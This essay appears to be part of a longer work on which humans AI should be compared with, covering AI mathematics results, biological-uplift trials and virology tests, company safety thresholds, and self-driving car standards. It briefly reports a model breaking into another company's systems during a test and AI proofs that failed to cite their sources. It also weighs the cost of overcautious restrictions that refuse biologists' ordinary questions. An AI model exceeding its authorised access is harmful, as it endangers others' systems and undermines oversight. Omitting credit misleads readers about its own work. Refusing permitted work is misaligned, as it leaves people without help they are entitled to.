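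How impressive it is to solve an open problem depends on who has already tried. For Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems, which is separate from the benchmark used in its team competition, mathematicians estimated how many people had seriously attempted each problem, with answers ranging from 2–4 to 50–100. If all attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, three failures rule out only a success rate above about 63% per attempt, with 95% confidence, while 100 failures rule out a rate above about 3%.

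Many open problems have had very little attention. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, drew a random sample of 200 conjectures from recent mathematics papers and gave OpenAI's models up to three attempts at each. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and 84% of these passed a check by a language model, though no expert reviewed them. Of the counterexamples from the first two attempts that passed, about 60% were standard ones that a specialist would think to try. One was the trivial group, which has a single element, and the mathematicians who posed the conjecture may have forgotten to exclude it. Solving such a problem is weak evidence of how a model compares with a mathematician who has spent a month on it.

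The mathematicians who had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, were about the strongest comparison group in mathematics. They had failed for more than 160 years, even with a $1 million prize on offer (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, and two organisations behind Lean endorsed it the next day.

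Skeptics of AI's mathematical ability can reasonably ask whether the famous problems it has solved just happen to suit it. This is harder to argue about a problem that people named beforehand. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that proving the hypothesis was the result people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

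A famous success doesn't show how often AI succeeds. Adamczewski and Bloom note that companies announce the problems their systems solve but not the ones they fail on, and often don't disclose the cost. A fixed list of problems helps with this. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős problems by 29 October, and many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved only two in its official run. Stronger models, larger budgets or human help could each explain some of the difference.

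### What Alpöge's guidance changes

Alpöge wrote that he had found the proof "working with Claude", so a mathematician and a model together outdid 160 years of mathematicians. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that, by his account, he began with an easier setting and steered the work towards one where he might be able to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end.

The proof is good evidence that a strong mathematician with Claude can do what no mathematician had done without AI. Those mathematicians include Alpöge himself, who had been drawn to the problem since he was a student. The proof is weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof without months of guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician. He may be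 right, but the proof isn't enough to show whether he is. A better test would measure how far Claude gets alone and how far other mathematicians get with the same model. If the other mathematicians get nowhere, Alpöge's skill was probably essential, but if several of them come close, Claude deserves more of the credit.

When Epoch AI released its open problems, it said it would have to assess who did what in any joint solution, and that a result would mean more if the AI had done more of the conceptual work. Alpöge's account suggests that he and Claude each did some of that work.

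The unit distance conjecture is a better example for a claim about AI alone. In May 2026, an OpenAI system disproved this 80-year-old conjecture by Erdős. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) counts work on this problem among AI's "significant autonomous contributions" to mathematics. But outsiders cannot easily check how autonomous such work is, because companies often don't publish the prompts.

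### The best of about three machine-learning researchers

Most researchers never solve a famous problem, so we need a different test to find out whether AI can do their work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests one part of machine learning research, designing experiments and interpreting the results. Its eight tasks cover subjects such as choosing training data and training language models. The person or model being tested decides which experiments to run, and a separate AI system writes all the code, so coding skill makes little difference. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

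The human baseline came from 24 people who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They were paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the subject beforehand, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. There were 24 attempts at eight tasks, so the standard was, on average, the best of three attempts. The best of three people will on average beat 75% of the group they come from, so this standard is higher than a typical researcher but much lower than the best researcher in the field.

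The main score, the compute multiplier, compares how much computing the expert and the model need to get equally good results. If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a result that the model reaches in 20, the model scores 2.

| Who designed the experiments | Compute multiplier | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 |
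| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 |

Only Opus 5.5 was clearly ahead of the experts. Its advantage was mostly speed, since its final results were only about 14% better than theirs on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the expert's solution scores 1. Each attempt cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

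None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. Of the experts' submissions, 20% followed existing recipes, 72% combined known methods, and 8% modified a known method. A critic who says that AI can't do research because it only recombines known ideas is comparing it with better scientists than these experts, or with these experts when they do better work.

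The experts did have some advantages. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The tasks also had a clear score to aim for, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. However, four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts it was compared with had seen the rule.

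TasteVal supports the claim that the best models can design machine-learning experiments as well as good researchers once somebody has set the goal. It doesn't test whether models can choose a problem worth working on. Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work covered more of the work surrounding experiments, and no model met the standard for employees.

### Ten problems that people had already solved

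First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI on problems that came up in research and whose solutions are still unpublished. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, June 2026) reports how four AI systems did on ten such problems. Each system had 24 hours and no human help, and about 30 specialists judged the proofs without knowing which system had written them. If a proof that needed at most minor revisions counts as a solution, the systems solved six, five, five and one of the problems, and seven between them.

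No mathematician took the test, although *Nature* reported that the models had not lived up to the skills of top mathematicians, and Husain (2026), in *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won*, told Gulf News readers that people were still winning. The people who contributed the problems had already solved them, with as much time as they needed, so the human score was 100% by design. The organisers had also tried several AI models on the problems beforehand, for up to 30 minutes each, and the models had solved none of the ten that went into the test. As with GPQA's experts, the selection favoured the people whose answers had helped decide which questions were included.

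Most contributors described how hard their problem had been, which gives a rough idea of what a human score might mean.

| Field of the problem | Time the contributors needed | AI systems that solved it |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial topology | 3 to 4 hours | 4 of 4 |
| Computability theory | several days | 3 of 4 |
| Metric geometry | 2 weeks, at a third of their working time | 0 of 4 |
| Stochastic equations | 4 to 5 weeks, as a group | 1 of 4 |
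| Lattice theory | 4 to 5 months, for two people | 2 of 3 (one system failed to run) |

A leading mathematician would probably do badly on most of these problems in 24 hours, especially those outside their own field. "Top mathematicians" here means ten different groups of specialists, each of which solved a problem in its own subject, and the group behind the stochastic equations problem said it had needed people with different expertise.

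The comparison should also take into account what the person has read. Richard Schwartz contributed a problem closely related to one he had spent about four years solving, on and off. He guessed that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't might need years. Three AI systems solved it by adapting his published proof, so the fair comparison is with the student who has read that paper. None of the systems gave him proper credit, and two didn't cite the paper at all, which the organisers say would count as plagiarism in a person's work.

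Later models did much better. In October, First Proof (2026) reported results on ten new problems, with proofs of up to 12 pages. ProofCouncil, an academic system that combines several models, solved nine, and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36 in total. The other three systems solved four, three and none, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Each problem was solved by at least one system. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. The new problems may have been easier or harder than June's, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but the headline "humans won" would not fit the October results.

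### A famous problem and a researcher's job

Solving a famous problem takes only one success, after any number of failed attempts and at any cost, but a working researcher has to make progress on most of the problems they take on, within a budget. They also have to choose problems that are worth the time and produce results other people can use. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of First Proof's ten problems but only two of the 68 Erdős problems, so how strong a mathematician it appears to be depends heavily on which list is used.

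Nearly every working mathematician is good at the job without having proved the Riemann hypothesis, and an AI could be too. An AI that did prove it could still be poor at much of what mathematicians do. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving theorems, but say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can do this.

Researchers can test part of this question with a fairly simple measurement that is still missing. First Proof could give its next ten problems to working mathematicians in the right fields who haven't seen them, allow them the same 24 hours as the AI systems, and have the same referees mark all the answers without knowing who produced them. Some of the mathematicians could work alone and others with AI. The results would show how the systems compare with mathematicians who don't already know the answers.

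## Which humans should claims about danger and safety use?

The danger that an AI system will help somebody build a weapon depends on who uses it and what they could already do. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better a person does at a task with an AI system than without it.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 1,000 experts can already make a certain weapon and 100,000 people with some scientific training cannot. If AI brings 1% of the second group to the level of an ordinary expert, the number of people who can make the weapon doubles, but the weapon is no deadlier. If AI instead helps the experts make a weapon that kills ten times as many people, the worst possible attack is deadlier, but no more people can carry one out. A test that compares the model itself with experts doesn't directly measure either change.

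### The people named in company thresholds

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which commit them to stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain thresholds. Many of these thresholds refer to a kind of person.

| Framework | Danger | Person or group in the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Known biological or chemical weapons | A novice with a basic relevant technical background |
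| OpenAI, April 2025 | New and highly dangerous biological threats | An expert |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Faster AI research | A mid-career research engineer |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Known weapons | Someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | More advanced weapons programmes | A moderately resourced state programme |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Faster AI research | An entry-level researcher |
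| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction | An actor with low to medium resources |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes uplift to novices from uplift to experts. A model that gives novices meaningful help with known threats reaches the "High" threshold, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat reaches the "Critical" threshold, and OpenAI must work out what safeguards would be enough before developing it further. The "novice" is closer to a science student than to the average adult, who has no relevant technical background.

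The High threshold doesn't specify how many novices the model has to help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the thresholds, points out that it could mean 0.01% of them or all of them. The lower figure would be hard to test for. If AI enabled one novice in 10,000 to succeed, a trial that gave AI to 77 novices would have less than a 1% chance of including such a person. A 95% chance would require about 30,000 novices.

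Anthropic has moved away from comparing AI with a researcher. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating entry-level research, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgment than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It rewrote its policy that month, and since version 3.1, in April, the threshold has clearly referred to AI doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities. This avoids having to decide what an entry-level researcher can do. However, such a doubling may take longer to notice, because a company can test a model on a junior researcher's tasks before it can tell that the whole field has sped up.

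OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds don't specify a human for comparison either. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework. Most of the framework dated from 2023 and no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI was still using the Critical threshold on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced that its model Astra had reached it. With the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The standard is the strength of the systems' defences. Comparing Astra with human hackers could show how much worse the threat had become, but it isn't needed to establish that the threat exists.

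Unlike the *Levels of AGI* scale, these thresholds don't use percentiles of skilled adults. That makes sense for misuse, because the danger depends on what a user can do with the model, which the model's percentile doesn't measure.

### Expert virologists and a written test

The best-known comparison between AI and experts on biological risk is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Its questions are about solving practical problems in virology laboratories and leave out explicitly hazardous material. Each question comes with several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look things up, but could not use AI or ask colleagues.

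Expert virologists answered 22.2% of questions correctly, although they were asked only about their own specialties. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) reports a score of 44% for OpenAI's o3. The best model in the original study did better than 94% of the experts.

The all-or-nothing scoring may make the difference look larger than it is in practice. Each question has between four and ten statements. If every question had five and errors were independent, an expert who judged 74% of statements correctly would get 22% of questions fully right (0.74⁵), while a model that judged 85% correctly would get 44%. The table's last column gives the same estimate for everyone.

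| Who took the test | Questions fully right | Statements right, if each question had five |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet but no AI | 5.1% | 55% |
| Expert virologists | 22.2% | 74% |
| Novices with AI | 27.7% | 77% |
| o1 | 35% | 81% |
| o3 | 44% | 85% |

Someone who tossed a coin for each of five statements would get about 3% of questions fully right, so the novices without AI were not far above guessing. The type of work determines whether the second or third column is more useful. If one wrong step ruins an experiment, the score for whole questions is the better guide, but a person who can spot a mistake and try again may lose little from one bad piece of advice.

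Companies still use the test, though not always in the same form. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) lists a multi-select version. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers only the 107 of the 279 questions that don't need images. It cautions that the human scores it cites come from questions chosen to suit each expert, and that the test measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack.

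### Novices with and without AI

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give AI to some novices at random and not to others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) did this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that model steps in producing a virus. About half had only the internet, while the rest also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI.

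The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed them, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and superforecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without.

So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it doesn't show that AI was useless. AI users did somewhat better in four of the five tasks, and they usually got further through a task even when they didn't finish it. The researchers' best estimate is that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with a modest benefit, a large one or slight harm.

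Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found much larger gains on written questions and computer-based tasks. Average accuracy was about 5% for novices without AI and just over 17% for novices with it, or about 3.4 times as high. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

| Task | Without AI | With AI | Who took part |
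|---|---|---|---|
| Three central laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 153 people, assigned at random |
| Growing cells in the laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% | the same 153 people |
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | ten people, alternating between conditions |
| A similar written test on human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | the same ten people |
| A long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | some of 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds |

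The written results come from only ten people, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy. They alternated between tasks with AI and tasks without it instead of being randomly assigned to one or the other. Comparing each person's results with and without AI controls for differences in ability, but ten people are too few to represent novices in general. Participants in the design task were assigned at random, and AI didn't help them. Everyone had received the key research paper, which may have removed the part of the work where AI would have been most useful.

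Novices with AI beat the experts on both written tests in the table, where the experts scored 22.2% and 31.0%. On a third test, in molecular biology, the novices with AI scored 25.3% and the experts scored 32.5%. The laboratory trial used models from the same period and found nothing close to AI turning novices into experts, although someone could truthfully report that from the written tests.

### Why beating experts does not settle the question

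A good answer is useful only to someone who can ask the right question and act on the answer. Experts wrote the VCT's questions in technical language that describes the problem precisely. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which details to mention, and may not notice the model's mistakes. Hong and colleagues found that AI users rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. Two in five AI users never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

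Novices also get less from the models than the models can provide. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, about twice the score of novices with AI. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better, though in a laboratory somebody still has to handle the equipment.

These obstacles may not last. The models in both studies date from 2025, and much stronger ones are now available. People are also getting more used to working with AI. OpenAI has started to test how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can do by itself (Turner 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). If machines could do the physical work too, a novice's lack of skill would no longer offer much protection.

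A model that scores below experts isn't necessarily safe either. Reed and colleagues suggest that a score below experts' can serve as a natural threshold for ruling out risk. But novices without AI got 5.1% on the VCT, so a model that scored 15% would be below the experts and still do about three times as well as the people it might help. To rule out uplift for novices, a company should compare the model with novices who have the internet. Experts are a better standard for ruling out uplift for experts, although even an expert can learn from a weaker colleague who knows something different.

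The average novice in a trial also differs from a determined attacker, who might have years to practise, money for equipment and friends with useful skills. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. For some dangers, the likely user is a professional. A state that wants to spread propaganda can hire people as skilled as the debaters in the persuasion experiments, so it gains from AI only if AI is better, faster or cheaper than they are.

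### What companies report about their human baselines

The *STREAM (ChemBio)* standard asks companies for details that would have prevented some of this confusion. A report should describe the people tested and give their scores, the margin of error, the time allowed and the time they actually spent on a typical question. It should mention any differences between the human test and the model's, such as experts answering only questions in their own field. It should also describe how the researchers motivated people, because experts who don't try hard set a low baseline, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is.

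If a company has no human baseline, it should explain why and offer another standard, such as a score that a panel of experts agreed in advance would worry them. Comparing a model only with its predecessors is riskier, because each step can look small. If five models in a row each raised novices' chance of success by 20% over the previous level, the fifth would make it about 2.5 times what it was before the first (1.2⁵). OpenAI's framework avoids this problem by measuring help against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT.

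Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025, published before STREAM existed. The reports on OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave human scores for the VCT but no labelled margins of error for the models' results. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave margins of error but compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that Gemini had improved, but not whether it was better than an expert. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and roughly level on the other three.

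Even that repair has a flaw, which they acknowledge. Gemini took the VCT as ordinary multiple choice, while the experts had to find every correct statement, which is much harder. The format matters a good deal. In OpenAI's report, o3 and o1 tied at 59% on multiple choice, but they were nine points apart on SecureBio's harder version. When a human baseline from one version of a test appears beside a model's score on another, it can be worse than no baseline, because the comparison looks fair.

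### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles for self-driving cars, which can endanger their passengers and everyone else on the road. The principles must aim for the cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for Britain's roads to be safer overall than they would be without the cars.

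The first requirement is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that drivers are distracted for 10% of all miles, when they crash three times as often as a careful driver, and drunk for 2%, when they crash ten times as often. If a careful driver has one crash in a given distance, the average driver has 1.38:

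88% × 1 + 10% × 3 + 2% × 10 = 1.38

A careful driver therefore has about 28% fewer crashes than average. A self-driving car with 20% fewer crashes than average would make the roads safer, but it would crash about 10% more often than the careful driver.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has compared its cars with both kinds of driver. In 2025 it reported that over 56.7 million miles, its cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers in the areas where it operated. If the invented numbers in this example were right, that would be 79% fewer than a careful driver. The result would reverse only if drunk and distracted drivers raised the average far more than they do in the example. About 30% of American road deaths involve a drunk driver, so removing all of those deaths would still leave 70% of the total.

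Waymo's other comparison uses NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"), a computer model of a driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Arizona and simulated what would have happened if NIEON or Waymo's software had been driving the car that had to react to someone else's mistake. NIEON avoided 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's software avoided 75%.

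| Waymo compared with | Kind of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All human drivers in the same areas | Miles driven on public roads | 85% fewer serious-injury crashes |
| A model of an always attentive driver | Simulated fatal crashes | 75% of crashes avoided, against 62.5% |

Waymo's software does better in both comparisons, but its lead over the attentive driver is much smaller and less certain. The percentages would fit 12 and 10 crashes avoided out of 16, for instance, which is a difference of only two crashes. They also can't be turned into ordinary crash rates. The researchers chose these cases because somebody had died, so the real drivers avoided none of them, just as human mathematicians score zero on open problems. Waymo also built both the software and the driver model it was compared with.

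NIEON also differs somewhat from the driver in the British Act. It is always attentive, which makes it better than any person in that respect. But it mainly describes how quickly and how well a driver reacts once there is danger. A careful driver also avoids danger, for example by slowing down near a school.

Crash rates don't always reflect this kind of care. In December 2025 Waymo announced a software recall after its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses in Texas. A careful driver would rarely do that, and it would be a serious fault even in a car with an excellent average record. So besides setting a lower crash rate, the Act's standard lets a regulator object to specific behaviour before anybody is hurt.

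The careful driver is the kind of idealised human that Buckner objects to in claims about intelligence, but the objection is weaker here. A scientist who asks whether machines see as people do needs to know how people actually see, but a law can reasonably demand better driving than people usually manage. British courts already judge human drivers by what they would expect of a competent and careful driver.

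### What a cautious standard costs

For misuse, the cautious choice is to consider the least skilled person who could do serious harm with the model's help. A company that follows this rule will sometimes restrict a harmless model, which will then refuse biologists' ordinary questions and teach students less. Safeguards also cost money. The monitoring OpenAI introduced in 2026, after one of its models broke into another company's systems during a test, adds about 20% to the computing needed, according to Constantin.

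Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. If releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do 1,000 times as much harm as adding them needlessly, the company should add them whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 0.1%. A trial that finds no significant uplift in 153 people can't bring the chance that low. So a strong score on an expert test is enough reason to add safeguards for now, even though it doesn't prove that the model helps novices do more than before. But it doesn't justify keeping every restriction forever. Larger trials with current models could show which restrictions are unnecessary, and companies can give verified scientists fuller access in the meantime.

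The harm from caution is easier to count for cars, since people die in ordinary crashes while safer cars wait for approval. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. If self-driving cars with 20% fewer deaths than average replaced a tenth of all driving, they would save about 800 lives a year. If a regulator delayed approval until the cars matched the careful driver in the earlier example, who has 28% fewer deaths than average, those 800 lives would be lost in each year of delay. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND estimated in 2017 that allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver would generally save more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect.

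The strongest reply is that not everyone would benefit. A careful driver who switched to a car only 20% safer than the average driver would take more risk than before, while a drunk driver would take far less. The number of lives saved therefore depends on whose driving the cars replace. A driverless taxi that takes people home from bars at midnight may replace some of the worst drivers on the road, but one that replaces a sober taxi driver at noon has to be considerably safer to save any lives.

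This makes the average driver a poor guide to what a particular service will do, even for a regulator who cares only about the total number of deaths. The Act's second requirement, that roads become safer overall, is closer to the right test for that regulator because it compares the roads with and without the cars. If a car would pass that test but be less safe than the careful driver, a regulator could allow it at the times and places where it would replace the most dangerous driving. Waymo's record suggests that the best systems may not need this exception, but weaker competitors might.
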